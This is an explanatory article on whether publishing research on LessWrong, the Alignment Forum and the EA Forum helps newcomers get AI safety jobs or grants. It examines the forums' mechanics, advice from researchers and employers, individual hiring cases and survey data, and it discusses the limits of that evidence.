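# Posting research on LessWrong and the EA Forum to get hired in AI safety

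## What is the advice, and why is it given?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means getting such systems to act as people intend. People who want to work in AI safety often hear that they should publish on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where much of the field's informal discussion happens. They might write up an idea, do a replication (repeat a published experiment to see whether its result holds) or report on a project that took a few days. Employers can then see what the writer can do, and researchers can correct the mistakes.

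### The three forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about rationality, meaning how to reason and decide well. He also wrote about the dangers of AI, and many of the readers he attracted cared about both subjects, so the site came to host AI safety research too. A donor-funded nonprofit runs it today.

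According to the LessWrong FAQ, readers vote each post and comment up or down, and the resulting score is its karma. A user's karma is the total for everything they have written. Votes from users with more karma count for more, and anyone can cast a strong vote by holding the button down, so a post with 40 karma may have had far fewer than 40 voters.

Karma affects who sees a post. The home page ranks recent posts with a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Every post sinks with time, but upvotes slow its fall. Moderators also sort new posts into two classes. Frontpage posts, which every visitor sees by default, have to be of lasting interest and try to explain rather than persuade. Personal blogposts can be about almost anything, but a reader has to switch them on or go looking for them. Moderators also "curate" about three Frontpage posts a week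 and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically more than half of the subscribers open the email.

The Alignment Forum started in 2018 and is much narrower. The LessWrong team runs it on the same software and database, and a board that includes people from the major alignment organisations oversees the big decisions. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, from places such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. Only members can post without review. Several existing members have to be excited about a person's work before that person can join, even if they do alignment research for a living. When the team polled 34 early users on what they wanted to read, new theoretical research scored 4.4 out of 5, new machine learning research 4.2, clearer write-ups of existing research 3.7, and typical forecasts of when advanced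 AI will arrive 2.2.

Everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too. For a LessWrong post to appear on the Alignment Forum, where it has a separate karma score, a member or administrator has to promote it. Non-members can also submit a post directly to the Alignment Forum. The post appears on LessWrong immediately, and the team decides within three days whether to accept it for the Alignment Forum, giving at least one sentence of explanation if they refuse. So the practical way for a newcomer to reach alignment researchers is to post on LessWrong. Promotion is also weak evidence that a post is worth reading, because someone the forum trusts thought it was worth other researchers' time.

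*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) is a complaint by a researcher whom the moderators refused membership after what the post describes as a long and opaque process. The researcher had co-written a review on the Forum with summaries of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, but could not answer comments on it there. Under the August 2021 FAQ, people whose posts are promoted can at least join the discussion of their own work.

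The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can, so AI safety shares the front page with quite different causes. Anyone can post, comment or vote, even without karma. The front page ranks posts by recency and karma, and readers can give particular topics more or less weight. Karma reflects what voters wanted to see more of, which is not quite the same as quality. Lizka and Ben, two members of the team behind the site, have discussed renaming its "Top" sorting to make clearer what karma measures, and moving opinion posts about the community off the default front page.

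Authors often post the same text on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, and the karma scores can differ widely, so an employer needs to know which forum a score came from to interpret it. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022), a guide to teaching oneself the skills for engineering jobs in the field, received 168 points on the EA Forum and 59 on LessWrong. A May 2024 post about the hiring needs of technical safety teams received 55 on the EA Forum and 140 on LessWrong.

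### Why a post might tell an employer something

A research employer wants to know things an application does not show directly, such as whether the applicant picks sensible questions and notices when a result is wrong. A hiring signal is observable evidence of an ability that the employer cannot observe directly.

In older professions, employers can learn much of what they need to know about a candidate from a CV. A medical degree, for example, means that examiners have already checked most of what a hospital needs to know. AI safety has few credentials like that. In a July 2023 career review, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated that only around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI. It told readers to study on their own because university courses in the subject probably did not exist yet.

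Research vacancies are also crowded. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* (2026), an event page from an organisation that trains people for the field, contrasts research postings, which draw dozens of qualified applicants, with non-research postings, which often bring in only a few. An employer with dozens of plausible CVs can set a work test, a sample task for applicants, but somebody has to design it and mark the answers. A public post already exists, and a stranger can read it in ten minutes without ever having met the writer. (The same contrast suggests that people who follow the advice by writing research posts are heading for the more crowded side of the market.)

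How well a post signals ability depends on how much harder it is for a weak candidate to produce than for a strong one. To take an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people apply for research jobs and 100 of them could do the work well. Half of the able applicants have a careful replication online, and so do one in twenty of the other 900. An employer who interviews only people with a replication would meet 50 able applicants and 45 others, so the chance that an interviewee is able rises from one in ten to slightly better than even. Now suppose that half of the others could also produce something that looks just as careful. There would then be 450 of them alongside the 50 able applicants, and the replication would be worthless as a signal because the chance would be back to one in ten.

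The employer in this example also misses the 50 able people who never posted anything. Even when posting helps the applicants who do it, not having posted can be a poor reason to reject someone.

Motivation, like ability, is hard for employers to observe. Someone who has spent unpaid evenings on a safety problem and written up the results has given some evidence that they care about the work, which matters to small organisations with a strong sense of mission.

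### Three claims in one piece of advice

The advice to post your work on LessWrong combines at least three claims. The first is that a post shows the writer's ability to people who could not otherwise see it. The second is that readers will reply with objections and pointers to earlier work, and that the writer will improve as a result. The third is that people who hire, or who know people who hire, will come to recognise the writer's name.

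Posting can bring useful feedback, recognition or evidence of skill without bringing all three. A beginner whose post gets a few votes and two blunt comments has not impressed many employers, but may have learned more from the comments than from a month of working alone. A writer of popular commentary on AI news may be well known to employers in the field without having shown that they can run an experiment.

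Each benefit is also available elsewhere. A friend with some research experience can give feedback on a private draft, and an afternoon at a conference can produce acquaintances faster than a year of posting. The case for forum posts is partly that they provide all of these benefits at once to someone who has no such friend and lives far from conferences.

### Who gives the advice

The forum's own staff give the mildest version of the advice. In the 2021 FAQ, they recommend four introductory series of posts to newcomers, then suggest writing up some thoughts and sharing them on LessWrong "to get feedback". They present this as a way to learn and don't mention jobs. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* page still included the suggestion in November 2026, although commenters had pointed out long before that the reading list was out of date. One commenter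 had found the FAQ in late 2021 and taken it "quite seriously/literally". They started with the first series on the list and found it a confusing introduction.

John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) connected posting research with getting paid. Wentworth was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He had no employer, chose his own research questions, and published most of his results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He had received several grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Each application took him about a day to write, and he got a decision about a month later.

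His argument for posting starts from the state of the field. Alignment researchers did not agree on what the main problems were, let alone on methods, so anyone with a new approach had to spend a lot of effort explaining why it might work. A funder could not judge the plan without that explanation. Wentworth passes on a rough model from Oli, one of the fund's managers, in which a successful applicant for an alignment grant usually has one of the following:

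- an application that by itself shows an understanding of the problem and a real research strategy, which is rare
- a reference from somebody the fund managers know and trust
- visible writing online that shows the same understanding and strategy, with LessWrong posts and comments as the central example

Newcomers rarely have the reference or manage the application, so Wentworth expected online writing to be the main path. He thought it would also help with the other two, because posts and comments eventually produce social connections, though slowly for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and discussion teaches the writer how to explain a plan. His account therefore includes all three claims. He acknowledged a weakness in the learning claim, since experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, though they are much more likely to respond if the writer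 messages them and asks.

This account is narrower than the advice people now draw from it. Wentworth was writing about grants for independent research, and a fund takes a smaller risk in paying for one person's plan than an organisation does in hiring a colleague. He wrote mostly for people who already had the technical skills, which he thought probably meant graduate-level education. He also called his view of the grantmakers speculative and noted that nobody at the fund had endorsed it. He had already written a fair amount on LessWrong before he left his job as a data scientist in late 2018, and his first grant came about a year later, in late 2019.

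Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) advises readers to look for hard-to-fake signals of competence to show employers, and to build them into projects they would learn from anyway. It rates a replication of a machine learning paper as good, a replication with public code as better, and public code plus a blog post about the lessons as better still. Even failed research is a better signal with a blog post about the failure. Replication suits this purpose because at least one employer, DeepMind, described being able to reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours as a rough test for its research engineer role.

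Rogers-Smith mentions LessWrong mainly in connection with funding. He writes that people without trustworthy signals or a respected referee should still consider applying for a grant immediately, but that they might improve their chances by first doing an alignment project and posting it on LessWrong. He says little else about posting, which comes last in his list of ways to engage with the alignment community, after career advising, living near other researchers, conferences and local groups. His main advice for the early years is to become excellent, and to go wherever the mentors are good enough to make that happen. He places demonstrating competence later, when someone starts applying for competitive positions.

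Richard Ngo (2023), a former DeepMind researcher, gives mentorship even more weight. In *AGI safety career advice*, he tells people with little research experience that their main priority should be finding the best mentor they can, for instance in a professor's lab or through an internship. He recommends replicating papers and then extending them as training, but does not tell alignment newcomers to post the results on a forum. He gives public writing a larger role in his section on governance, the study of how laws and institutions should handle AI. There he suggests picking one neglected topic and writing about it, and thinks a complete beginner could plausibly produce a post or paper that advances the subject within six months. His one story about getting hired, which involves no posts, is about a friend who held four jobs at four leading alignment organisations. None of the jobs existed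 until she approached the organisation and proposed that it hire someone with her skills.

The 80,000 Hours review from the same year likewise puts other steps first, mainly engineering jobs, PhDs, internships and research programmes for newcomers. Its closest equivalent to the forum advice is a suggestion that people who want to enter academia could write a survey paper in their spare time, partly to master a topic and partly to show a graduate school or an employer that they love research enough to do it for fun.

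More recent advisers are more direct about jobs. They tell newcomers that public research output is their best credential, whether it comes from a prestigious PhD programme or from someone working alone, and that people do get jobs from posting on LessWrong. Their reasoning is again about signalling. Employers have very little information about applicants, every applicant wants to look like the perfect fit, and finished public work is harder to fake than enthusiasm in an interview. The same advisers also tell newcomers to look for a mentor, apply for fellowships (short training programmes, often with a supervisor) and talk to researchers in person, because, they say, people find jobs in the field through contacts more often than through job boards.

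## Who has been hired this way, and how often does it happen?

Michael Aird is one of the few people who have given figures for their job search before and after they started posting. He came across effective altruism in late 2018, while teaching at an Australian high school. He had done a research-focused honours year and published a paper, but in an area of psychology with little relevance to the jobs he now wanted.

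In 2019 Aird applied for about 30 roles, mostly research jobs at EA organisations, and got two offers, one in operations and one in research. In 2020 he wrote many posts for the EA Forum and a fair number for LessWrong, applied for about 11 roles, and got four offers, all for research. His success rate rose from about 7% to about 35%.

These are small numbers, but luck alone is not a great explanation. If every application had had the same chance of success in both years, at least four of the six offers would have landed among the 11 applications of 2020 only about one time in 28. So something probably did change, and Aird suggests five causes:

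- He now had a research job at an EA organisation on his CV.
- He had gone from teaching full-time to spending about a third of his week on unrelated work, which left far more time to build relevant skills.
- His posts showed employers what he could do and got his name around.
- Writing the posts pushed him to learn things.
- Readers' comments taught him more, and helped him see which questions were worth writing about.

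The first two would have helped Aird even if he had never posted. The other three depend on the writing, and together they cover all three claims behind the advice. The two groups aren't fully separate, though, because Aird wrote some of the posts for his research job. That job improved his CV and paid for some of his writing time, whereas someone posting in the evenings writes unpaid.

Aird received that first research offer before he had posted anything. In 2019, employers often rejected him on his CV, but he tended to do reasonably well when he reached a work test or an interview. Both offers he received that year followed work tests. The test for the research job was more or less to write an EA Forum post on a set topic. Aird is almost certain he would not have got the offer without the test, because he lacked the background the organisation had asked for. He later published his answer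 as one of his first posts.

Aird's story is therefore good evidence that writing can show an employer something a CV doesn't. It is weaker evidence that the writing has to be public, because the employer got what it needed from a private test. But Aird thinks posting earlier might have brought him an offer sooner, since more employers would have had something to look at besides his CV. He is unsure how far this applies to other people.

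Not all of his roles were in AI safety. In 2020 he worked for Convergence Analysis, which studied existential risks in general, held a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and then joined Rethink Priorities, a think tank that covers several causes, including animal welfare. Much of the work in jobs like these is reading widely and writing clear reports, so a good forum post is close to a sample of the job. It is less similar to the daily work of an engineer who trains and tests models.

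### What employers and funders report

Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford), a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, wrote in the same public question-and-answer thread as Aird that a thoughtful and engaging EA Forum post was one of the best ways for a would-be researcher to stand out. He added, "I've seen a lot of great hires distinguish themselves like this." He was wary of recommending unpaid work, which was why his organisation paid its interns.

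Wildeford hires people, so his testimony deserves some weight. But he gave no numbers, and an employer has much more reason to remember good posts by people it hired than by people it rejected. In the same thread, an economist whom Rethink Priorities had also hired thought he had been competitive because he combined training in economics with broad knowledge of EA topics. He recommended reading the Forum and discussing it with other people, perhaps in a reading group, but did not mention posting as a reason he was hired.

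In *Supporting online connections*, a member of the team that runs the EA Forum describes more than four months of testing ways for the site to help people find each other. The team had heard of people spotting talent through well-written posts. It also talked to 17 people who had sent many private messages on the site, and learned that they had found collaborators, noticed promising newcomers and received requests for advice. When the team asked more than ten hiring managers about help with recruitment, about half had no interest in a long list of candidates, but a couple were very enthusiastic.

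Funders sometimes read what applicants have posted. One respondent to a 2023 survey of Forum users said the most useful thing about the site was reading people's posting histories to understand their perspectives, especially when evaluating them for grants. But after discussing this use in two calls with grantmakers at EA Funds, the Forum team concluded that seeing an applicant's work on the Forum saved some time at best and did not decide who got funded. According to four conversations with regrantors, who give out grants from a larger funder's budget, most of them were not searching beyond their existing networks and instead funded projects they happened to come across.

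That seems to conflict with Wentworth's view that online writing is the main path to a grant for a newcomer without references. A couple of calls are too few to settle the question, and the Forum team wanted to know whether to build a new feature, not whether old posts help. Still, they are a reason to doubt that funders routinely discover strangers by browsing.

The most convincing case is another respondent to the 2023 survey, who wrote a post to show initiative while applying for a job. That application failed, but somebody at a different organisation read the post and encouraged the respondent to apply there. The respondent, who now has that job, had not been planning to apply and probably wouldn't have without the post. The published version of the response omits the names of both organisations and the subject of the post, so the job may have had nothing to do with AI.

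### Cases in technical AI safety

Steven Byrnes is the strongest technical case. He worked as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, and wrote about AI safety on LessWrong when he had time outside his job and caring for his children. In 2021 he announced that he had received a grant "out of the blue" for a year of full-time research. He thanked Beth Barnes and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, chosen at random, decides where it goes. He has stayed in the field since and now does his research at Astera, a nonprofit institute.

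Byrnes has since written that he could not have got into the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though he did not say in his announcement that his posts had won him the grant. Much of his praise is for the comment threads, where he has had long discussions with people he came to know well. It is therefore unclear from his account how much the forums helped by getting his work noticed and how much by teaching him. He was also already a professional physicist, unlike most people who follow the advice.

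Robert, a software engineer from Los Angeles, was hired by Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, after reporting a bug in the site. He found the bug in February 2022 while writing a LessWrong post asking which alignment organisations hired people to work remotely. His report led to a short conversation with Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, about remote work and Lightcone's approach to hiring. In April he messaged Ruby to ask about interviews. After several calls, a couple of technical screenings and a work trial at the office, he started in July.

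The post led to this job by putting Robert in contact with Lightcone. They might not have talked without it, though he might also have made contact by email. His question about remote work gave no evidence that he could write software, and Lightcone used its own tests to find that out. The job was to work on the LessWrong website rather than to do alignment research.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has blogged a great deal, but he told 80,000 Hours that his success was "mostly luck", particularly in entering his research area when it was exciting but tiny. A careers call had put him in touch with established researchers. He then took a year out after his degree, did three internships at different AI safety labs, and got an offer from Chris Olah to join the interpretability team at Anthropic.

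Near the end of the interview, Nanda discusses blogging as a way to overcome perfectionism. He challenged himself to write a post every day for a month. He credits the challenge with introducing him to his partner and producing some of the public work that helped his field grow, but not with getting him a job.

Nanda's account of a hire he made himself is more relevant to what employers respond to. Josh Engels's interpretability research as a PhD student convinced Nanda that he was excellent, so Nanda persuaded him to leave the PhD early and join the team. Public research can evidently get someone recruited before they finish their training, though Engels did his in a doctoral programme, which usually provides supervision and time.

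Some well-known careers only partly fit the advice. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* lists Joseph Bloom among the successes of its funding programme. Its grantmakers gave him $25,000 in July 2023, six months into his independent research, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund cites the software library he released with the money and his collaboration with DeepMind. Bloom published research posts on LessWrong, but the two he reported to his funders came out after the grant, and he told them that neither had been particularly popular there.

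Posting may well have helped Daniel Kokotajlo get hired, too. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI progress that turned out to be impressively accurate. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later and suggests that the company had noticed the forecast. That explanation comes from Alexander, not from Kokotajlo or OpenAI. Most of the forecast also covered years still to come, so when OpenAI hired him, a reader could judge only the reasoning and perhaps the first year of predictions.

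Even people who give this advice may have got their own jobs in other ways. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* states outright that people get jobs from posting on LessWrong, but gives no example. Its writer got a job at BlueDot after teaching BlueDot's course material at a university, which had already shown that they cared about the organisation's mission.

Aird, Byrnes and Robert, the people named here who give the forums some credit for a job or a grant, all started between 2020 and 2022. Manifund says the number of AI safety researchers is growing massively in 2026, so a newcomer now has to stand out among more researchers than they did.

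### The 2023 survey of Forum users

The EA Forum team surveyed its users in August 2023 and received 609 valid responses. Cheng (2024), in *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*, published some of the results, including what had happened in respondents' careers over the previous year because of the Forum. People who had posted did better than people who had neither posted nor commented:

| Because of the Forum, the respondent... | Had posted | Had neither posted nor commented |
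|---|---|---|
| applied for a job | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| applied for a grant | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| applied for a job and got an offer | 6.8% | 2.6% |

Posters were about 1.4 times as likely to have applied for a job but 2.6 times as likely to have received an offer, so their higher application rate probably doesn't explain the whole gap in offers. People who had only commented were also more likely to apply for jobs, at 19.0%, but Cheng reports little effect on their other career outcomes.

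However, the survey answer "I applied to a job because of the Forum and was given an offer" also covers people who saw a vacancy on the site and applied in the ordinary way. The Forum carries job advertisements and "Who's hiring" threads, and the team knows that some of them have led to hires. The 2.6% who got offers without posting or commenting cannot have got them because of anything they wrote on the Forum that year. Some of the 6.8% presumably found their jobs in the same way.

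There is also likely to be a selection effect, meaning a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than what they did. People who post may be keener to work in the field, know more people in it and spend more time on the site. Some already work at EA organisations and post as part of their jobs, as Aird did, so the job leads to the posts.

A selection effect alone could produce the survey's figures. Suppose that each year 8% of keen job-seekers and 2% of everyone else get an offer through the Forum, whether or not they post. If 80% of posters are keen job-seekers, but only 10% of the people who never post or comment are, then 6.8% of the first group and 2.6% of the second will get offers, exactly as in the survey. The two groups probably differ less than this in reality, so posting may well have some effect, but the survey can't show how large it is.

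The percentages also represent few people. If 200 of the respondents had posted, 6.8% would be about 14 people. The sample also overrepresented enthusiasts, with 78.7% reporting considerable or high engagement with effective altruism, compared with 48.9% in the EA Survey, which covers the wider movement. Rethink Priorities reweighted the responses to correct for this, but reweighting can only adjust for measured characteristics. Cheng adds that the survey covered an unusual year for effective altruism, and that she did not double-check the analysis, which a former colleague had written.

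### Forums compared with conferences

In the 2024 EA Survey, 4.1% of respondents said they had made an interesting and valuable new personal connection through the EA Forum in the past year, and 2.6% said they had made one through LessWrong. Far more respondents named EA conferences (31.6%), existing personal connections (30.8%) and local groups (28.2%). Both forums' figures had fallen since 2022, from 7.1% for the EA Forum and 4.1% for LessWrong.

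These percentages measure connections rather than jobs, and they include everyone who answered the question, many of whom had probably never posted. They therefore can't show what share of posters met somebody useful. They do suggest that someone who mainly wants to meet people in the field would do better to book a conference before starting a blog.

The Forum did better on another question, where 22% of highly engaged respondents named it as one of the largest positive influences on their ability to have an impact. Only 5.3% of them had made a valuable connection through it, so most of its value to them must have come from something other than meeting people, probably reading.

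Even the low figures for connections may be too high. In the 2020 EA Survey, 5.9% of respondents said they had made a valuable connection through the Forum. *Supporting online connections* reports that the Forum team later followed up with some of them and revised its estimate to about 2%. The team member who wrote it suspected that the figure for conferences would also fall after a follow-up, because people forget what they had in mind and some connections seem less valuable in hindsight.

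According to a rough estimate in the same document, an attendee at an EA Global conference makes about eight connections on average, and perhaps 1% to 5% of connections result in something concrete, such as a collaboration or a job. That works out to 8 to 40 concrete results per 100 attendees. The percentages are a guess, and many of the results would be joint projects rather than jobs. Even so, it is hard to find a reason to think that posting works better than attending a conference.

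### Why success stories can't give a success rate

Stories from people who were hired because of a LessWrong post don't show how often posting leads to a job, because that also depends on how many people tried. Suppose 20 people have told such stories. If 100 people had posted in the hope of a job, the success rate would be 20%, and posting to get hired would be excellent advice. If 5,000 had, the rate would be 0.4%.

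The people who could supply the missing number have little reason to come forward. Someone who gets a job through a post has a pleasant story that others ask to hear, but someone who writes six posts, hears nothing and goes back to their old career is unlikely to write about it. Because of this survivorship bias, the visible cases are mostly successes. There isn't much evidence outside the forums to correct for the bias either. *Thank You For Your Time*, a study of job-seekers in effective altruism, describes the existing evidence about their experiences as mostly anecdotes.

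Knowing how many people tried wouldn't be enough to show how much posting helps, because some of those hired would have been hired anyway. Aird had a research offer before he posted, and he did well in work tests whenever employers let him take one. A fair estimate of how much posting helped him would have to subtract the offers he would have received in 2020 with a better CV, more free time and no posts.

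Training programmes are easier to judge than forum posting because they know who took part. LessWrong and the EA Forum can count how many people post, but they have no list of those who posted in the hope of a job and later gave up. Nanda has mentored about 50 people, mainly through MATS, a selective programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and about seven of them now work at leading AI companies. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* puts the chance of getting a job after BlueDot's course at around 30%. Both figures are subject to selection effects, since the programmes choose promising people.

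## What should a newcomer publish, and what feedback can they expect?

In his 2025 advice for people entering interpretability, Nanda recommends that newcomers study the basics for at most a month, then practise on throwaway projects for two to four weeks. They then start on work they might publish.

### From the basics to a first write-up

Nanda counts a month as about 200 working hours, or 20 weeks at ten hours a week. The learner writes a simple large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that writes text and code, and learns the main techniques for studying one. Nanda also recommends reading some papers, but warns against reading for months before running any experiments.

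Mini-projects come next. These are research exercises of about one to five days that people do mainly to learn. Nanda sorts research skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they got something right. A bug in an experiment shows up within minutes or hours, but it can take weeks to learn whether the experiment was worth running, and months to learn whether the idea behind the project was any good. He wants beginners to start with the skills that give fast feedback and take their project ideas from others, for instance by replicating a paper and extending it a little. He also wants them to spend at least an hour after each project going over what went wrong. Publishing a write-up is optional.

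The learner then moves on to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they drop the project by default and continue only if it is going very well. They write up the sprints that went well. A full-time learner who used the whole first month would finish their first sprint after roughly seven to ten weeks.

At this stage Nanda becomes much keener on publishing. He calls public research output "your best credential" because it is concrete proof that someone can do research and find something interesting.

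This advice is more selective than the usual suggestion to post your projects, and a newcomer who follows it could finish half a dozen mini-projects without publishing any. Nobody else would have corrected their mistakes in that time, so it seems worth posting a mini-project that happens to produce a clear result.

### What makes a post convincing

Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) draws on his experience supervising more than 20 papers, and he thinks the advice also suits careful blog posts. He recommends choosing one to three specific claims and building everything else around them, because readers remember a few sentences at most. One trustworthy example is enough to show that a model can behave in some way, but claiming that models generally do requires evidence from a wide range of cases.

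A useful experiment would have come out differently if the claim it tests were false. A new method also needs a baseline, which is the result of using the obvious alternative. For example, someone who changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity should compare that with rewriting the model's instructions, and put as much effort into the instructions as into their own method.

Writers can also mislead themselves by choosing the best-looking examples or by thinking of a hypothesis after seeing the data. Nanda recommends including some randomly selected examples and keeping track of which predictions came before the results. He is also strict about statistics, and cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology findings. Findings with p-values of 0.005 or below held up 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result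 at least that extreme if there were no real effect.

The post should link to the code, so that a sceptic can rerun it, and explain what earlier researchers had already done. For example, Nanda and his colleagues showed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. They had to make clear that other people had found such directions for other concepts, and that the new part was finding one for refusal.

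Admitting limits helps too. When Nanda reads a bold claim, he assumes it is false and looks for ways it could be wrong. If he finds one the authors haven't checked, he generally stops reading.

Honest negative results can be good evidence of ability. In a job advertisement for its interpretability team, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for people who like writing up their results "even when they're null". But as Nanda also points out, a newcomer's project may have failed because the researcher was incompetent or unlucky. The writer therefore has to show that their method works somewhere before anyone will care that it failed elsewhere.

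### Which posts can a stranger check?

A replication is the easiest kind of post to check because a hiring manager can compare its numbers with the original paper's in a few minutes. An extension, such as trying the same method on a new model, is harder to check. The reader can compare the replicated results with the paper but has to rerun the code or trust the writer for the new ones. But an extension also shows a little of how the writer chooses what to do next.

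A reader who already knows the subject can quickly check an explanation of someone else's work, while other readers could easily miss a mistake if the writing is fluent. A good explanation shows that the writer understands the material and can teach it, but not that they can get an experiment to work.

New conceptual proposals, such as a theory of why alignment is difficult, are the hardest to judge. There may be no numbers to compare or code to run, so the reader has to work through the argument and know enough earlier work to tell whether it is new. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to stop being confident in bad ones. A manager with ten minutes can't easily tell whether a newcomer's confidence is justified. Theory is therefore a risky choice for a first post, though someone who wants to do theoretical research will have to publish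 some eventually, as Wentworth did.

Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, would have newcomers choose a project that resembles the job they want. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he tells people who want to work in interpretability to do an interpretability project and put it on the code-sharing site GitHub. He imagines two applicants with similar machine learning backgrounds and good ideas, one of whom has also finished a three-month interpretability project with public code and a report. Three months is short compared with the five years or so of education they both have, but Hobbhahn thinks the project makes a huge difference to the employer. It is evidence of the applicant's skill, and finishing it is some evidence of their productivity and endurance. Applying for more of the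 same work suggests that they enjoyed it.

His own experience supports the claim about recognition. Several people and organisations had asked him to apply for a job or help with a project, almost always citing one of his blog posts as the reason. But he wasn't a beginner, as he was doing a PhD in machine learning when he looked for safety jobs in 2022. He reached the final stages at several organisations that year but got no offers. He thinks they were right to choose the other candidates.

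### An illustrative replication

This example and its numbers are invented. A paper reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can detect whether a large LLM is reading a true or false statement. It correctly classifies 95% of plain statements ("Paris is in France") and 92% of negated ones ("Paris is not in Japan"). A newcomer wonders whether this also holds for a small open model, which anyone can download and run cheaply.

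The newcomer's probe is right on 94% of 400 plain statements, so that part replicates. It is right on only 58% of 400 negated statements, where guessing would get 50%. The margin of error on the 58% is about five percentage points, so the probe is at best slightly better than guessing.

There are at least three possible explanations. The newcomer's code could have a bug, the small model might handle negation poorly, or the probe might have picked up on something other than truth. Running the same code on the paper's original model gives 91% for negated statements, close to the published figure, so a bug is unlikely. The newcomer then asks the small model directly whether each negated statement is true. It answers 83% correctly, so it seems to handle negation fairly well. The best guess is therefore that the probe picked up on something other than truth.

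The write-up starts with a three-sentence summary of what replicated, what didn't and the likely reason. One figure shows the accuracy for both models and both types of statement, with error bars, a line at 50% and the result of asking the small model directly. In the rest of the post, the newcomer describes the method, lists 20 randomly chosen mistakes and acknowledges testing only one small model. The code comes with instructions for reproducing the figure on a fresh machine.

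| Part | What a hiring manager could infer | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The writer can choose something small enough to answer | Whether they have good ideas of their own, as the paper supplied most of this one |
| Summary | They can report a partial failure without hiding it | Whether the result is right |
| Figure | They know what to compare a result with | How many other analyses they tried and left out |
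| Code | They can get an experiment to run, and others can repeat it | How much of it they wrote, or how they would cope with a large shared codebase |
| Full post | They can explain a method and look for other explanations | How long it took, or what they are like to work with |

The test on the original model is probably the most impressive part, because it shows that the newcomer doubted their own code before doubting the paper. The gap in the code row matters a lot for some jobs. According to Nanda, weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising, and a few hundred lines of tidy experiment code aren't enough to show that someone is a strong engineer.

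### Forum post, paper or repository?

A newcomer could also publish the same work as a paper on arXiv, a free archive where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. Nanda thinks outsiders recognise an arXiv paper as research much more easily than they do a blog post, and that producing one takes little extra effort once a high-quality post exists. A first-time author needs an endorsement from someone who has already put several papers on arXiv.

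A workshop paper goes through peer review, usually for a small event attached to a large machine learning conference. The standard is much lower than for the conference, and Nanda thinks people overestimate how good a paper has to be for a workshop or arXiv. The newcomer does have to meet a deadline and wait for a decision. A code repository on its own is good evidence for an engineering job, but a hiring manager has to read the code to find out what the project was for.

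For most newcomers it makes sense to publish a forum post with a linked repository first, because it is quick and readers can comment on it. If the result still seems right after readers have commented, the author can turn it into a paper.

### What do employers ask for?

Anthropic comes closest to endorsing the advice. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it tells applicants to put any interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their resume. The page carried this advice in November 2026, when the field was no longer tiny.

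Anthropic's fellowship pays people to spend four months on safety research with a mentor, and it does not require a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time. A good post may therefore be most useful to a newcomer as a way into a fellowship, which could later lead to a job.

MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants. It lists blog posts, along with publications and open-source projects, as evidence that someone can do research, and advises applicants to publish posts to build a track record. But the application for the round starting in January 2027 also included a 20-minute reasoning test, and applicants who reached the empirical work test took a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors could then add their own interviews and work tests.

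Other employers put less emphasis on public writing. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, asks for a deep interest in AI safety, good communication and, for technical jobs, experience with machine learning and software. A post could help show any of these, but Redwood doesn't ask for one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, says in its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertisement that it judges candidates "primarily through work tests". Its careers page also lists interviews and an in-person trial as possible stages. Writing a post might help somebody prepare to apply to an employer like this, but they would still have to take the work test.

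The test can look a lot like a post, as it did for Aird. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up with a summary. Anyone who had already written up a few mini-projects would have practised almost exactly this task. Commenting on Hobbhahn's post, Nanda said that he learned far more from his application task, then ten hours long, than from a CV, and that he accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper.

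*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of applications and results from several MATS cohorts, found that an applicant's publication record was the strongest single predictor of whether they published after the programme. This result comes from the two cohorts that had a score for publication record, which were small, with 21 and 87 fellows. It is unclear whether forum posts counted towards the score.

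Mentors' ratings were harder to predict. Everything measured in the application explained between 8% and 34% of their variation, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards, so an employer who relied on tests alone would make many mistakes too.

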